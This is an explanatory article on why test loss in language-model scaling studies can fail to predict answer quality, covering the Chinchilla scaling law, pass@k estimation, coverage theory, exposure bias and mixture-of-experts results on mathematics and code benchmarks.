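# Why test loss can mislead in scaling-law studies, and when to add sampling-based benchmarks

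## What do test loss, scaling laws and sampled benchmarks measure?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The largest models cost too much to train more than once or twice, so researchers train many small ones, measure how good each is, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. They then use the scaling law to decide how to build the large model. The usual measure of how good a model is is test loss, its average error in predicting held-out text, which is the same kind of text as the training data but isn't used in training.

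People who use these models mostly want correct answers, such as a program that runs or a sum that comes out right, rather than a low test loss. Test loss and answer quality tend to improve together as models grow, and scaling studies rely on this. But when a study compares two training methods, a choice that barely changes the loss can still change how often the answers are correct.

### Cross-entropy

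Suppose the held-out text contains the sentence "The kettle is boiling." and the model has received "The kettle". It gives the next token, "is", a probability of 0.5. It then receives "The kettle is" and gives "boiling" 0.25. After receiving "boiling" too, it gives the full stop 0.8. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the three penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, 0.77, is the cross-entropy in nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. If the model had given "boiling" only 0.01, the penalty for that token would have been 4.61 nats.

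Test loss is this average over a very large number of tokens. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the preceding words a person wrote, not from text it generated. Suppose the text is "The kettle is boiling" but the model would have chosen "purple" after "The kettle is". The low probability it gave "boiling" raises the loss, and the model then makes its next prediction from "The kettle is boiling", so it never has to continue from its own mistake.

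### The common scaling law

The formula that most later work starts from comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and fitted

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still suffer, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next; it should equal the entropy of natural text. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. The third is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Strictly speaking, the losses in the fit were smoothed training losses. Since the training runs used fewer tokens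 than the corpus contained, each batch was new to the model, and the training loss served as an unbiased estimate of the test loss.

The published constants were inaccurate because the original paper's fitting routine stopped too early and the paper rounded the data exponent. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

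With the corrected constants, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens should reach a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53 nats. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the same formula predicts about 1.97 nats. The second run uses nearly 5,000 times as much computation as the first and lowers the predicted loss by 0.56 nats. That leaves it only 0.16 nats above E, which has a standard error of 0.03. Anyone comparing training methods at that scale is comparing losses that differ in the second or third decimal place.

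Researchers mostly want to use the law to decide how to divide a compute budget between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed C one can replace D with C/(6N) and find the N with the lowest loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best ratio of tokens to parameters as C^((a−b)/(a+b)). Because a and b are nearly equal, the second exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes with scale. The corrected fit gives a ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter. The original constants implied about 70, which did not match how the team had trained Chinchilla.

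A known weakness of the formula is that it treats model size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Skaling* on a grid of 404 runs. Its average error was below 0.8 per cent inside the range of the fit, but grew to several per cent for runs in which size and data were badly mismatched. Raising the sum of the second and third terms to an extra fitted exponent cut the error on larger, unseen model sizes from 1.48 to 0.47 per cent.

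N and D are the only variables in either version. The constants depend on everything else about the training, which practitioners call the recipe.

### The training vocabulary

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token in a huge, general collection of text. The model's parameters start at random values, called the initialisation. The optimizer, commonly Adam or its variant AdamW, is the rule for updating the parameters based on the errors on each batch of text. The learning rate sets the size of these updates, and learning-rate decay is the schedule for reducing it during training. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Supervised fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training on worked examples of the behaviour developers want.

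Some of these choices visibly affect the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues got clearly worse results when they planned the learning-rate decay for a run more than 25 per cent longer than the real one, and they got lower loss with AdamW than with Adam.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, gives an example of a full training recipe. The team trained GPT models on a further 100 billion tokens of public Python code, using Adam with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that rose for 175 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. They then fine-tuned the models on correctly written standalone functions, which raised the share of test problems that the largest model solved on its first attempt from 28.8 to 37.7 per cent.

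### Four measurements

The percentage of problems solved is a different kind of quantity from a loss in nats, and a couple of measurements between the two are easy to confuse with either.

Test loss covers all the tokens of ordinary held-out text, most of which have nothing to do with any particular task. A narrower version covers only the correct answers to a benchmark. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, call it task loss; the term here is reference-answer loss. In their example from HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday scenes, a woman with a bucket is trying to bathe a dog that keeps dodging, and the correct continuation is "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again". They give the model the scene and this ending, take the negative log-probability of the ending alone, and divide by its length in bytes so that models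 that split text into different tokens can be compared.

HellaSwag also supplies three wrong endings. In one format of likelihood-scored benchmark, researchers compute the same loss for all four endings and count the question as correct if the right one has the lowest loss. In another, they list the endings in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. Bhagia and colleagues preferred the first format because models cannot handle the second until they have several billion parameters. The model doesn't generate any text in either format. The score also depends on the wrong endings, so accuracy can fall while reference-answer loss improves if a wrong ending gains probability faster than the right one.

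In a sampled benchmark, the model writes an answer and a program checks it. The model draws each token from its own probabilities and adds it to the text before drawing the next. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each. An answer counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem, however it is written. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the program compares the final number with the correct answer.

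A sampled benchmark accepts a correct answer in any form, while reference-answer loss considers only one of many valid solutions. Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs by BLEU, which measures textual overlap with a reference solution, and found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. BLEU is not a likelihood, so the result does not apply directly to reference-answer loss, but both measures depend on one particular solution.

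### pass@k

Sampling is random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The usual way to report results is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. Drawing exactly k answers and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the s correct ones, and compute for each problem

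pass@k = 1 − C(n−s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Take n = 10 answers with s = 2 correct, and k = 5. There are 252 ways to pick five answers from ten, and 56 ways to pick five from the eight wrong ones. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

Pass@5 is underestimated on average if we treat 2 in 10 as the model's true success rate and compute 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67. This is because s varies by chance, and a lucky set of ten answers raises the result by less than an equally unlucky set lowers it. For a model whose true success rate is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.67. Over many sets of ten answers, the estimator above averages exactly that value, while this shortcut averages about 0.59.

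Unlike test loss, the score also depends on how the researchers sample. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps when the model gets a hundred attempts.

### Why the field settled on loss

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a quantified law, and found that training or validation loss was the most common measure. It also warns that changing the metric can completely alter a study's results.

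The simplest reason to measure test loss instead of sampling answers is that it takes less compute. A model can score every token of a held-out text in parallel, but it has to generate an answer one token at a time, and researchers need many answers. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling laws to pass@k and used about 500 million samples for GSM8K alone, on a subset of only 128 problems. With n samples per problem, a success rate much below 1/n usually looks like zero.

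Loss also varies smoothly in ranges where pass rates can be zero. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters and no extra training on code solved none of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, so pass@1 could not have distinguished it from a far worse model, but its loss on Python would still have been measurable. In the Codex models, test loss fell as a power of model size. Pass rates also rose smoothly with the temperature tuned, but they followed an S-shaped curve.

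Low noise is a strong reason to use test loss, which averages over a great many tokens, but a weaker reason to use related measures such as reference-answer loss. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much scores varied over the last ten saved checkpoints of a model with about 1 billion parameters. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, reference-answer loss varied by 1.8 per cent and accuracy by 2.9 per cent. On Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, the two varied by almost the same amount, 0.75 and 0.77 per cent.

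An early study from OpenAI shows what followed from the preference for loss. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much pretraining on English helps a model that later trains on Python code. They trained some models on Python from scratch and others on text first, and measured the loss of both on held-out Python, 3 per cent of their code data. They then worked out how much additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to match the pretrained model's loss. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the answer was about a thousand times the Python it actually had. In general, when Python was scarce, this "effective data transferred" followed

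D_T = k · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

with D_F the amount of Python in fine-tuning, N the model size and k here just a constant (about 19,000). It is a clean result over four orders of magnitude in model size. But the definition counts a pretrained model and a from-scratch model as equals whenever their losses on Python match, although equal loss can hide different answers. The team ran none of the models' code. They did remark that loss gives simpler equations than accuracy on a downstream task, which is true and was a fair reason at the time.

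Hernandez and colleagues reused settings that earlier work had tuned for training from scratch on natural language. They tried other learning rates in a few cases when fine-tuning larger models on small datasets. None lowered the loss, though they acknowledged that the search was not comprehensive. Because they compared learning rates only by loss, they would not have detected one that left the loss unchanged but changed how often the generated Python ran.

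## How can two models have the same test loss but give answers of different quality?

Test loss weights every token of the held-out text equally, but a few tokens can decide whether a generated answer is right. The model also has to continue from its own output when it generates an answer, whereas test loss measures its predictions given the held-out text. Two models whose losses differ by a few thousandths of a nat per token can therefore have very different success rates.

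### A few tokens can decide an answer

Suppose a model writes solutions of 2,000 tokens, and 20 of those tokens (1 per cent) decide whether the solution is right. They might be a minus sign, a carried digit or the word that commits the solution to one method. The rest is wording and routine algebra. If the model gives the right choice a probability of 0.90 at each of the 20 tokens, and the choices are independent, it gets all of them right with probability 0.90^20, or about 12 per cent. Raising the probability at each token to 0.99 raises the success rate to 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. The loss on each decisive token falls by ln(0.99/0.90) = 0.095 nats. If such tokens make up 1 per cent of the held-out text, test loss falls by only about 0.001 nats per token.

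Another model could lower its loss by the same amount without solving any more problems. It would only need to predict the other 99 per cent of tokens slightly better, for example by giving the correct token a probability of 0.951 instead of 0.950. The two models would then have equal test loss but success rates of 82 and 12 per cent.

This effect depends heavily on the assumption that the 20 choices are independent. If the model got either all of them right or all of them wrong, depending on whether it had the right idea for the problem, the success rates would be 90 and 99 per cent and most of the effect would vanish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same calculation for long tasks. They assume that accuracy per step is constant and independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. A model with accuracy p then has an even chance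 of finishing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 7 steps at 0.90 and 69 at 0.99. They offer this only as an illustration, and their experiments contradict the assumption of constant accuracy.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence for the premise that only a few tokens matter. It compares Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if a checker marks them correct. On 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the base model had a pass@1 of 10.0 per cent and the trained version 19.3 per cent. The researchers then let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained version's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4 per cent of the tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4 per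 cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning.

The choices were clearly not independent, though. Each borrowed token becomes part of the text that the base model continues, and the answers nearly doubled in average length, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens. Just forcing the base model to open with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of the gain. Replacing 4 per cent of the tokens also means about 250 substitutions per answer, many of which probably made no difference.

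For long documents, test loss predicts answer quality better when it is averaged over only the relevant tokens. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy, so the two rank models in the same order) predicts results well for tasks on short texts but much less well for tasks on long ones. A variant called LongPPL, which counts only the tokens that depend on distant context, tracks long-document results closely. But *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found that LongPPL did worse than the ordinary average on written-out reasoning, with rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 against 0.82. The reasoning was short, so a correction for long contexts had little to correct. Averaging over selected tokens is therefore of little use without a way to find the ones that matter for the task at hand.

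*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of the averaging argument for the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) can confidently copy a string of zeros of any length, then at long enough lengths there is also a string with a single 1 that it copies as all zeros. The proof assumes that the model always outputs its most likely token. If the model gave the correct bit a probability of 1 in 10,000, the one wrong token has a loss of 9.2 nats, which adds 0.009 nats to the average over 1,000 tokens and only 0.0009 over 10,000, although the copy is equally wrong in both cases. A small transformer trained only on copying behaved as predicted, and so did Google's Gemma 3 4B, though with more noise.

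### The loss also depends on confidence

A model can lower its loss by being right more often, or by attaching better probabilities to the same answers. Suppose two models answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and each always gives its preferred answer the same probability. One is right 80 per cent of the time and gives its answers a probability of 0.80, so its loss is 0.50 nats. The other is right 84 per cent of the time but gives its answers 0.95, so its loss on each mistake is 3.0 nats instead of 1.6, and its overall loss is 0.52. The second model is more accurate but has the higher loss. By the formula that Veličković and colleagues derive, it would need an accuracy of almost 85 per cent to match the first model's loss.

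How often this happens depends on the data. The same team trained a small transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so lower loss nearly always meant higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses. Test loss is measured on text like the training data, where lower loss is more likely to mean higher accuracy, but benchmark problems may be less like the training data.

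### A mixture that mostly produces nonsense

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give an argument that separates likelihood from sample quality almost completely. They credit it to earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre. Let p be an excellent model and q a terrible one. Build a third model that picks one of them at random before each text, p with a probability of 1 per cent and q with 99. Its probability for a text x is

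0.01·p(x) + 0.99·q(x)

which is at least 0.01·p(x). Its loss on the whole text therefore exceeds that of p by at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats, however bad q is. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this is less than 0.005 nats per token, yet 99 in every 100 texts the mixture generates are nonsense.

Mixing can also make a mediocre model's samples look better. If p is mediocre and q reproduces training examples, the mixture produces convincing samples 99 per cent of the time, and its log-likelihood is again at most 4.6 nats below p's. Theis and colleagues were writing about image models, whose log-likelihoods could differ by thousands of nats, so a difference of 4.6 would have gone unnoticed.

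All of the mixture's extra loss comes at the start of the text. Its first predictions on held-out text are close to those of q, so its loss on the first sensible tokens is high. Each of those tokens also shifts the odds towards p. The odds are even once p has assigned the text so far 4.6 nats more log-probability than q has, and soon afterwards the mixture predicts as well as p alone. When the mixture generates text by itself, it has to produce those first sensible tokens from predictions that are close to those of q.

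Theis and colleagues also explain why the damage may be small in practice. Most applications supply an input, which can shift the odds towards p just as the sensible opening does. Suppose a question has 100 tokens and p predicts each of them better than q by 1 nat. The question then multiplies the odds in favour of p by e^100, easily overcoming a starting disadvantage of 99 to 1, so the answer comes from p. Such a model produces nonsense when it has no input but still does well on a benchmark.

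For the argument to apply to benchmark answers, the random choice must come after the question. The model then predicts the question as well as p does but answers badly 99 times in 100. The bound on its extra loss is still 4.6 nats per answer. A trained model has the same structure if it usually starts with a wrong approach and gives the right one a probability of a few per cent. Repeated sampling can still produce good answers, since a hundred samples from the mixture include at least one from p with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent.

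### Small errors add up over a long answer

Test loss is an average per token, but an answer is right or wrong as a whole. The excess loss per token (the part above E in the scaling law) times the number of tokens is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over whole texts is from the data's.

Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any event, such as "the answer is correct", can differ between the model's distribution and the data's. The difference is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens gives a divergence of 5 nats and a bound of 1.58, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The sharper Bretagnolle-Huber inequality still allows a difference of 0.997. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that a model's success rate is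 within ten percentage points of the data's, the excess would have to be below 0.00004 nats per token.

Real models diverge far too much from the data for their test loss to guarantee good answers. Chinchilla's excess loss of about 0.16 nats per token adds up to 80 nats over 500 tokens. Models like it still write sensible 500-token answers, but the size of the divergence alone doesn't determine how good those answers are. Two models can each be 80 nats from the data, one because of its word choice and the other because of its arithmetic.

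### The model's own words as context

Test loss doesn't measure what a model does after its own mistakes, because the model predicts each token from human text. When it generates an answer, it also has to continue from its own output, and this mismatch is called exposure bias. Suppose two models each have a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at every step of a 100-step solution. A model that never recovers from a mistake succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, while one that corrects half of its mistakes succeeds 61 per cent of the time. If the held-out solutions contain no mistakes of this kind, the two models can have the same test loss.

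Early evidence on how much exposure bias matters was mixed. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019) had models continue openings written by people and openings generated by the models. Continuations of the generated openings were somewhat worse, but the damage didn't seem to build up as the text went on. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) used different measures and found that the extra errors grew almost in proportion to length. Its measure of accumulated error had a correlation of only 0.40 with the models' cross-entropy. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) argues that exposure bias exists only relative to some standard other than likelihood, and that this standard depends on the task.

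A task with one right answer at each step removes this ambiguity. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best Qwen3 or Gemma 3 model tested, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the team rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a total as correct if it followed from the previous total, even if the previous total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

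Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may come from next-token prediction, since a text that already has many mistakes will probably contain more. If so, a lower test loss would not necessarily help. "Thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before each answer, did help. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to do this kept the same accuracy even when every earlier total was wrong. The difficulty of the step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a counter that only went up by one, and the counter stayed accurate where the running sum had failed.

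The effect is real, but its size depends on the task and on later training. It probably matters more for scaling studies than for finished products, because the studies usually sample from pretrained models that have had no reinforcement learning.

### The coverage principle

In the mixture example, good answers had a low probability but sampling could still find them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, built a theory on this distinction. (They are a different group from the one that released Codex.) Instead of asking how far the model is from the data on average, they ask how often it gives a response from the data far too little probability. Write d(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x in the data, and m(y|x) for the model's probability. Their coverage profile is

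Cov_N = Pr[ d(y|x) / m(y|x) ≥ N ]

where x is a random prompt and y a random response from the data. It is the share of the data's responses that the model underweights by a factor of N or more, so a smaller value means better coverage.

The KL divergence is the mean of the logarithm of the same ratio, while Cov_N describes the ratio's upper tail. Two models can have the same mean but different tails. Suppose that every response in the data is correct. Model A puts 95 per cent of its probability on incorrect responses and gives each correct response 1/20 of its probability in the data. Model B matches the data on 70 per cent of prompts, but on the other 30 per cent it gives each correct response 1/22,000 of its probability in the data. Both models have a KL divergence of 3.0 nats, and therefore the same cross-entropy.

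| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3.0 nats | 3.0 nats |
| pass@1 | 5% | 70% |
| pass@100 | 99% | 70% |
| Cov_2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Cov_100 | 0 | 0.3 |

Model B is far better for a user who wants one answer, but Model A overtakes it at 24 samples and is better for a user who can draw 100 answers and check them.

Best-of-N selection draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. When answers are either right or wrong, its expected score is pass@N. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N selection to work. If Cov_M is at most one half, then 2M·ln(1/ε) samples bring the expected score to within Cov_M + ε of the expected score of responses from the data. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this takes about 921 samples.

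Good coverage is also necessary, in a weaker sense. For any model and any N, there is some scoring rule under which best-of-N falls short of the data by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof uses a rule that rewards only the responses that the model underweights by a factor of 2N or more. Each sample from the model is then at most 1/(2N) times as likely to be rewarded as a sample from the data, so N samples reach at most half the data's score. A real benchmark may penalize poor coverage much less. If it accepts many different programs, a model can miss most of those in the data and still pass.

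### Why coverage improves faster than cross-entropy

A low divergence implies good coverage, since Cov_N is at most KL/(ln N − 1), but this bound is almost useless for long answers. With the 5 nats from the earlier example, the bound drops below 1 only when N exceeds 403, and reaches 0.1 only when N is about 10^22. Sampling does work for long answers in practice, so low cross-entropy can't be the only way to get good coverage.

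Chen, Huang and colleagues explain this with a rare event. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 cases and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61 per cent chance that the event never appears in the training set, in which case the model that best fits the data gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.001 because the model has missed just a thousandth of the data. Cross-entropy depends on how badly the model misses a response, while coverage counts only whether it does.

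Their main theorem extends this to sequences. Let K(r) be the number of models needed to represent the whole model class, so that every model is within r of a representative in log-probability. With n training examples and probability 1 − δ, the model with the highest likelihood on the training data satisfies, up to a constant factor,

Cov_N ≤ (1/ln N) · min over r of [ ln K(r)/n + r ] + [ ln K(c·ln N) + ln(1/δ) ]/n

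where c is a fixed constant. The first part shrinks as N grows. The second measures the model class only at a very coarse resolution, which stands for the responses that the training data never revealed. The length of the responses appears in neither, whereas the comparable bound for KL divergence has an extra factor that can grow with length.

The proof relies on the logarithm in the training loss. If a model gives a training example a probability at least N times lower than the true distribution does, its loss on that example is at least ln N nats higher. A model that underweights many training examples in this way therefore has a poor training loss. The best-fitting model can't have this problem, because by definition it fits the training data at least as well as the true distribution.

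For very rich model classes, K itself can grow with length. For one such class, the team replaces length with a rough count of the "pivotal" tokens, which are those that the preceding text leaves uncertain. This resembles the idea that a few tokens decide an answer, although an uncertain token isn't necessarily decisive.

Experiments on small artificial tasks agree with the theory. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained transformers to find paths through graphs that had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. At the end of training, KL divergence was proportional to path length, while coverage was the same for all three. In another experiment, 90 per cent of the graphs followed one hidden rule and 10 per cent followed the opposite rule, and the model couldn't tell which rule applied. KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved at first and then got worse as the model fitted the common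 rule more closely and the rarer one less well. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict on a related graph task. Standard fine-tuning gave the best cross-entropy and pass@1, but methods that stopped training on examples the model had already learned gave a much better pass@8.

The choice of optimizer may also affect answer quality in ways that test loss doesn't show. For a simplified model trained in a single pass, Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that plain stochastic gradient descent can produce coverage that worsens with sequence length, and that rescaling each update to a standard size removes the problem. They speculate that Adam has a similar advantage. Another theory is that answer quality depends on how flat a minimum the training reaches.

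### What the theorems assume

The main theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly. No real transformer matches it exactly, though Chen, Huang and colleagues prove weaker results without this condition. The theorem also describes the model that fits the training data best, not the one a real training run reaches. Prompts have to come from the same distribution in pretraining and in use, and the pretraining data has to contain good responses to the task. If only 10 per cent of the responses in the data are correct, a coverage error of ε can become an error of 10ε on the task.

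The definition also distinguishes responses by their wording, so two correct solutions with different reasoning count as different responses. A model can therefore have poor coverage of the data's solutions and still reach the right final answers. The guarantee applies to best-of-N selection, and Chen, Huang and colleagues say the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are unknown.

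Nobody can compute the coverage profile on real text, because d(y|x) is unknown. Malladi and colleagues use pass@k at large k as a substitute. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) does the same but warns that it is an imperfect measure of what a model can reach. Pass@k is still a more direct check than test loss, since it is computed from answers that the model generated.

### The gaps need excess loss

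Two perfect models could not differ in answer quality. Theis and colleagues point out that a model with zero KL divergence produces perfect samples. If every next-token probability matched the data, generated text of any length would have the same distribution as human text. Such a model would make the same mistakes as people at the same rate, so any two such models would be right equally often. Models with the same test loss can therefore differ in answer quality only if they have excess loss, meaning loss above the entropy of the data.

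Chinchilla's excess loss, the part above the irreducible loss E, is much larger than the differences in these examples, which needed only 0.001 to 0.01 nats per token. Differences on rare kinds of text can be smaller still. If competition mathematics makes up one token in 10,000, a model can be a full nat per token worse at it and add only 0.0001 nats to its test loss. Researchers also can't measure the excess directly, because they know E only from fitted curves. The standard error of E in the corrected fit is 0.03 nats, at least three times as large as any of these differences.

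## Do sampled benchmarks show differences that test loss misses?

Sampled benchmarks sometimes show differences between models with equal test loss, or rank models in the opposite order from test loss. In the best-documented example, adding parameters to mixture-of-experts models kept lowering their test loss, but past a certain point it made them worse at mathematics and programming. Training a model to predict several tokens at once can raise test loss while increasing the share of programming problems the model solves. Researchers don't always have to generate answers to detect such effects, though. In the mixture-of-experts case, the loss on a better-chosen text showed the same problem.

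### Mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately and holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with many such networks, called experts, and a small router. For each token, the router scores the experts and picks the k with the highest scores (top-k routing). Only those experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores. Sparsity is the share of experts that don't process a given token, or 1 − k/E for a layer with E experts. With 64 experts and k = 2, it is about 97 per cent.

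The total number of parameters limits how much the model can store. The number of active parameters, the ones a single token uses, sets the computation per token. Adding experts while keeping k fixed raises the total and leaves the active number almost unchanged, so developers can lower the loss with little extra computation. DeepSeek-V3 and many other large models use this design for this reason.

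Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, tested whether the answers improve as well. They trained 16-layer models, varying the width (the length of the vector that represents each token) from 512 to 2,048, the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256, and k from 2 to 16. At the largest width, they had the resources to train only some of the combinations. Every model trained on the same 125 billion tokens, of which 43 billion came from the web, 49 billion from scientific and reference text, 32 billion from mathematics and 1 billion from code.

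At a width of 1,024, each expert has about 6.3 million parameters per layer, or 100 million across all 16 layers. Going from 8 to 256 experts raises the total expert parameters from 0.8 billion to 26 billion, but with k = 2, each token uses only 0.2 billion of them.

The team used HellaSwag and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, as proxies for memorisation. They used GSM8K and GSM-Plus, which contains altered versions of GSM8K problems, as proxies for reasoning. They measured the models' accuracy and reference-answer loss on all four benchmarks.

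### More experts, lower loss, worse mathematics

With width and k fixed, every increase in the number of experts lowered both training and validation loss. TriviaQA and HellaSwag scores rose as these losses fell. On GSM8K and GSM-Plus, the loss on reference answers fell at first and then rose, and GSM8K accuracy stopped improving and in some cases declined. The loss on held-out text was still falling, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense.

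Nakamura and colleagues also compared models at matched loss by plotting each model's error rate against its training loss, including checkpoints saved during training. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, models with the same loss had about the same error rate, regardless of sparsity. On the mathematics benchmarks, the error rate depended strongly on sparsity, and models that used more parameters per token did better at the same loss.

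The reversal appeared only in models with many active parameters. When k and the width were small, sparser models were better at mathematics as well as at trivia. Researchers who piloted a scaling study on only the smallest models would therefore have chosen as many experts as possible, even if they had used GSM8K to decide.

The best results on mathematics came at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting inactive parameters as well as active ones. For 125 billion tokens, that means a model with about 6 billion parameters. The team attributes this to each expert training on less text as more experts are added. If the router sends each token to two experts (k = 2) and divides its choices evenly, each of 8 experts processes 31 billion tokens, but each of 256 experts processes only 1 billion. The team suggests that extra parameters help a model store facts, whereas learning to reason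 takes more training per parameter. It expects that a larger corpus could make sparser models the better choice for reasoning too, so the model size at which math results peak probably isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

One longer run changed both the amount and the mix of training data, which makes their effects hard to separate. The team trained a model with a width of 2,048, 16 experts and k = 2 on 1 trillion tokens, eight times the usual number. TriviaQA accuracy rose from 27.9 to 53.5 per cent, but GSM8K accuracy rose only from 31.8 to 36.3 per cent. The longer run drew at random from the full source collections, so mathematics made up about 7 per cent of the text instead of a quarter. The model saw about twice as much mathematics as in the usual run, but nearly twenty times as much web text.

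A separate set of models, used to test programming ability, was trained on 95 billion tokens of Python, in four passes over the same code, and 30 billion tokens of web text. As in the mathematics results, among models with many active parameters, the sparsest had lower pass@1 on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, despite lower pretraining loss. The contrast with test loss is less clear than for mathematics because the validation loss of the largest code models had not fully converged. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, compared with 1,319 in GSM8K.

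Nakamura and colleagues don't report repeating any run with a different random seed. But the same U-shape appears across several widths and values of k, and again in models with 32 layers, which would be unlikely if it came from seed noise alone. The exact number of experts at which the trend reverses is much less certain.

### Voting and reinforcement learning

A model that often fails on its first attempt may still give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, so a vote over many attempts would select it. To check this, the team drew 128 answers to each GSM8K problem at a temperature of 0.6 and took the most common final answer. Voting improved the scores, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer. The accuracy of single answers also declined at every temperature they tried.

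As the team sampled more answers to vote on, the decline shrank with k = 8 and grew with k = 2. They found no consistent rule, so much heavier sampling might still close the gap for some models.

They then trained the models further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. After 105 steps on GSM8K's training problems, all the models had improved, but the decline was still there. It also remained when they replaced the GSM8K problems with ones from MATH, a harder benchmark.

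The original pretraining corpus contained GSM8K's training problems and synthetic variants of them, which might have distorted the results. The team removed this material and pretrained again. The pattern was the same as before for single answers and voting, but the trends after reinforcement learning changed, which the team left for future work. The evidence that the pattern holds after reinforcement learning is therefore weaker than the evidence that it holds with voting.

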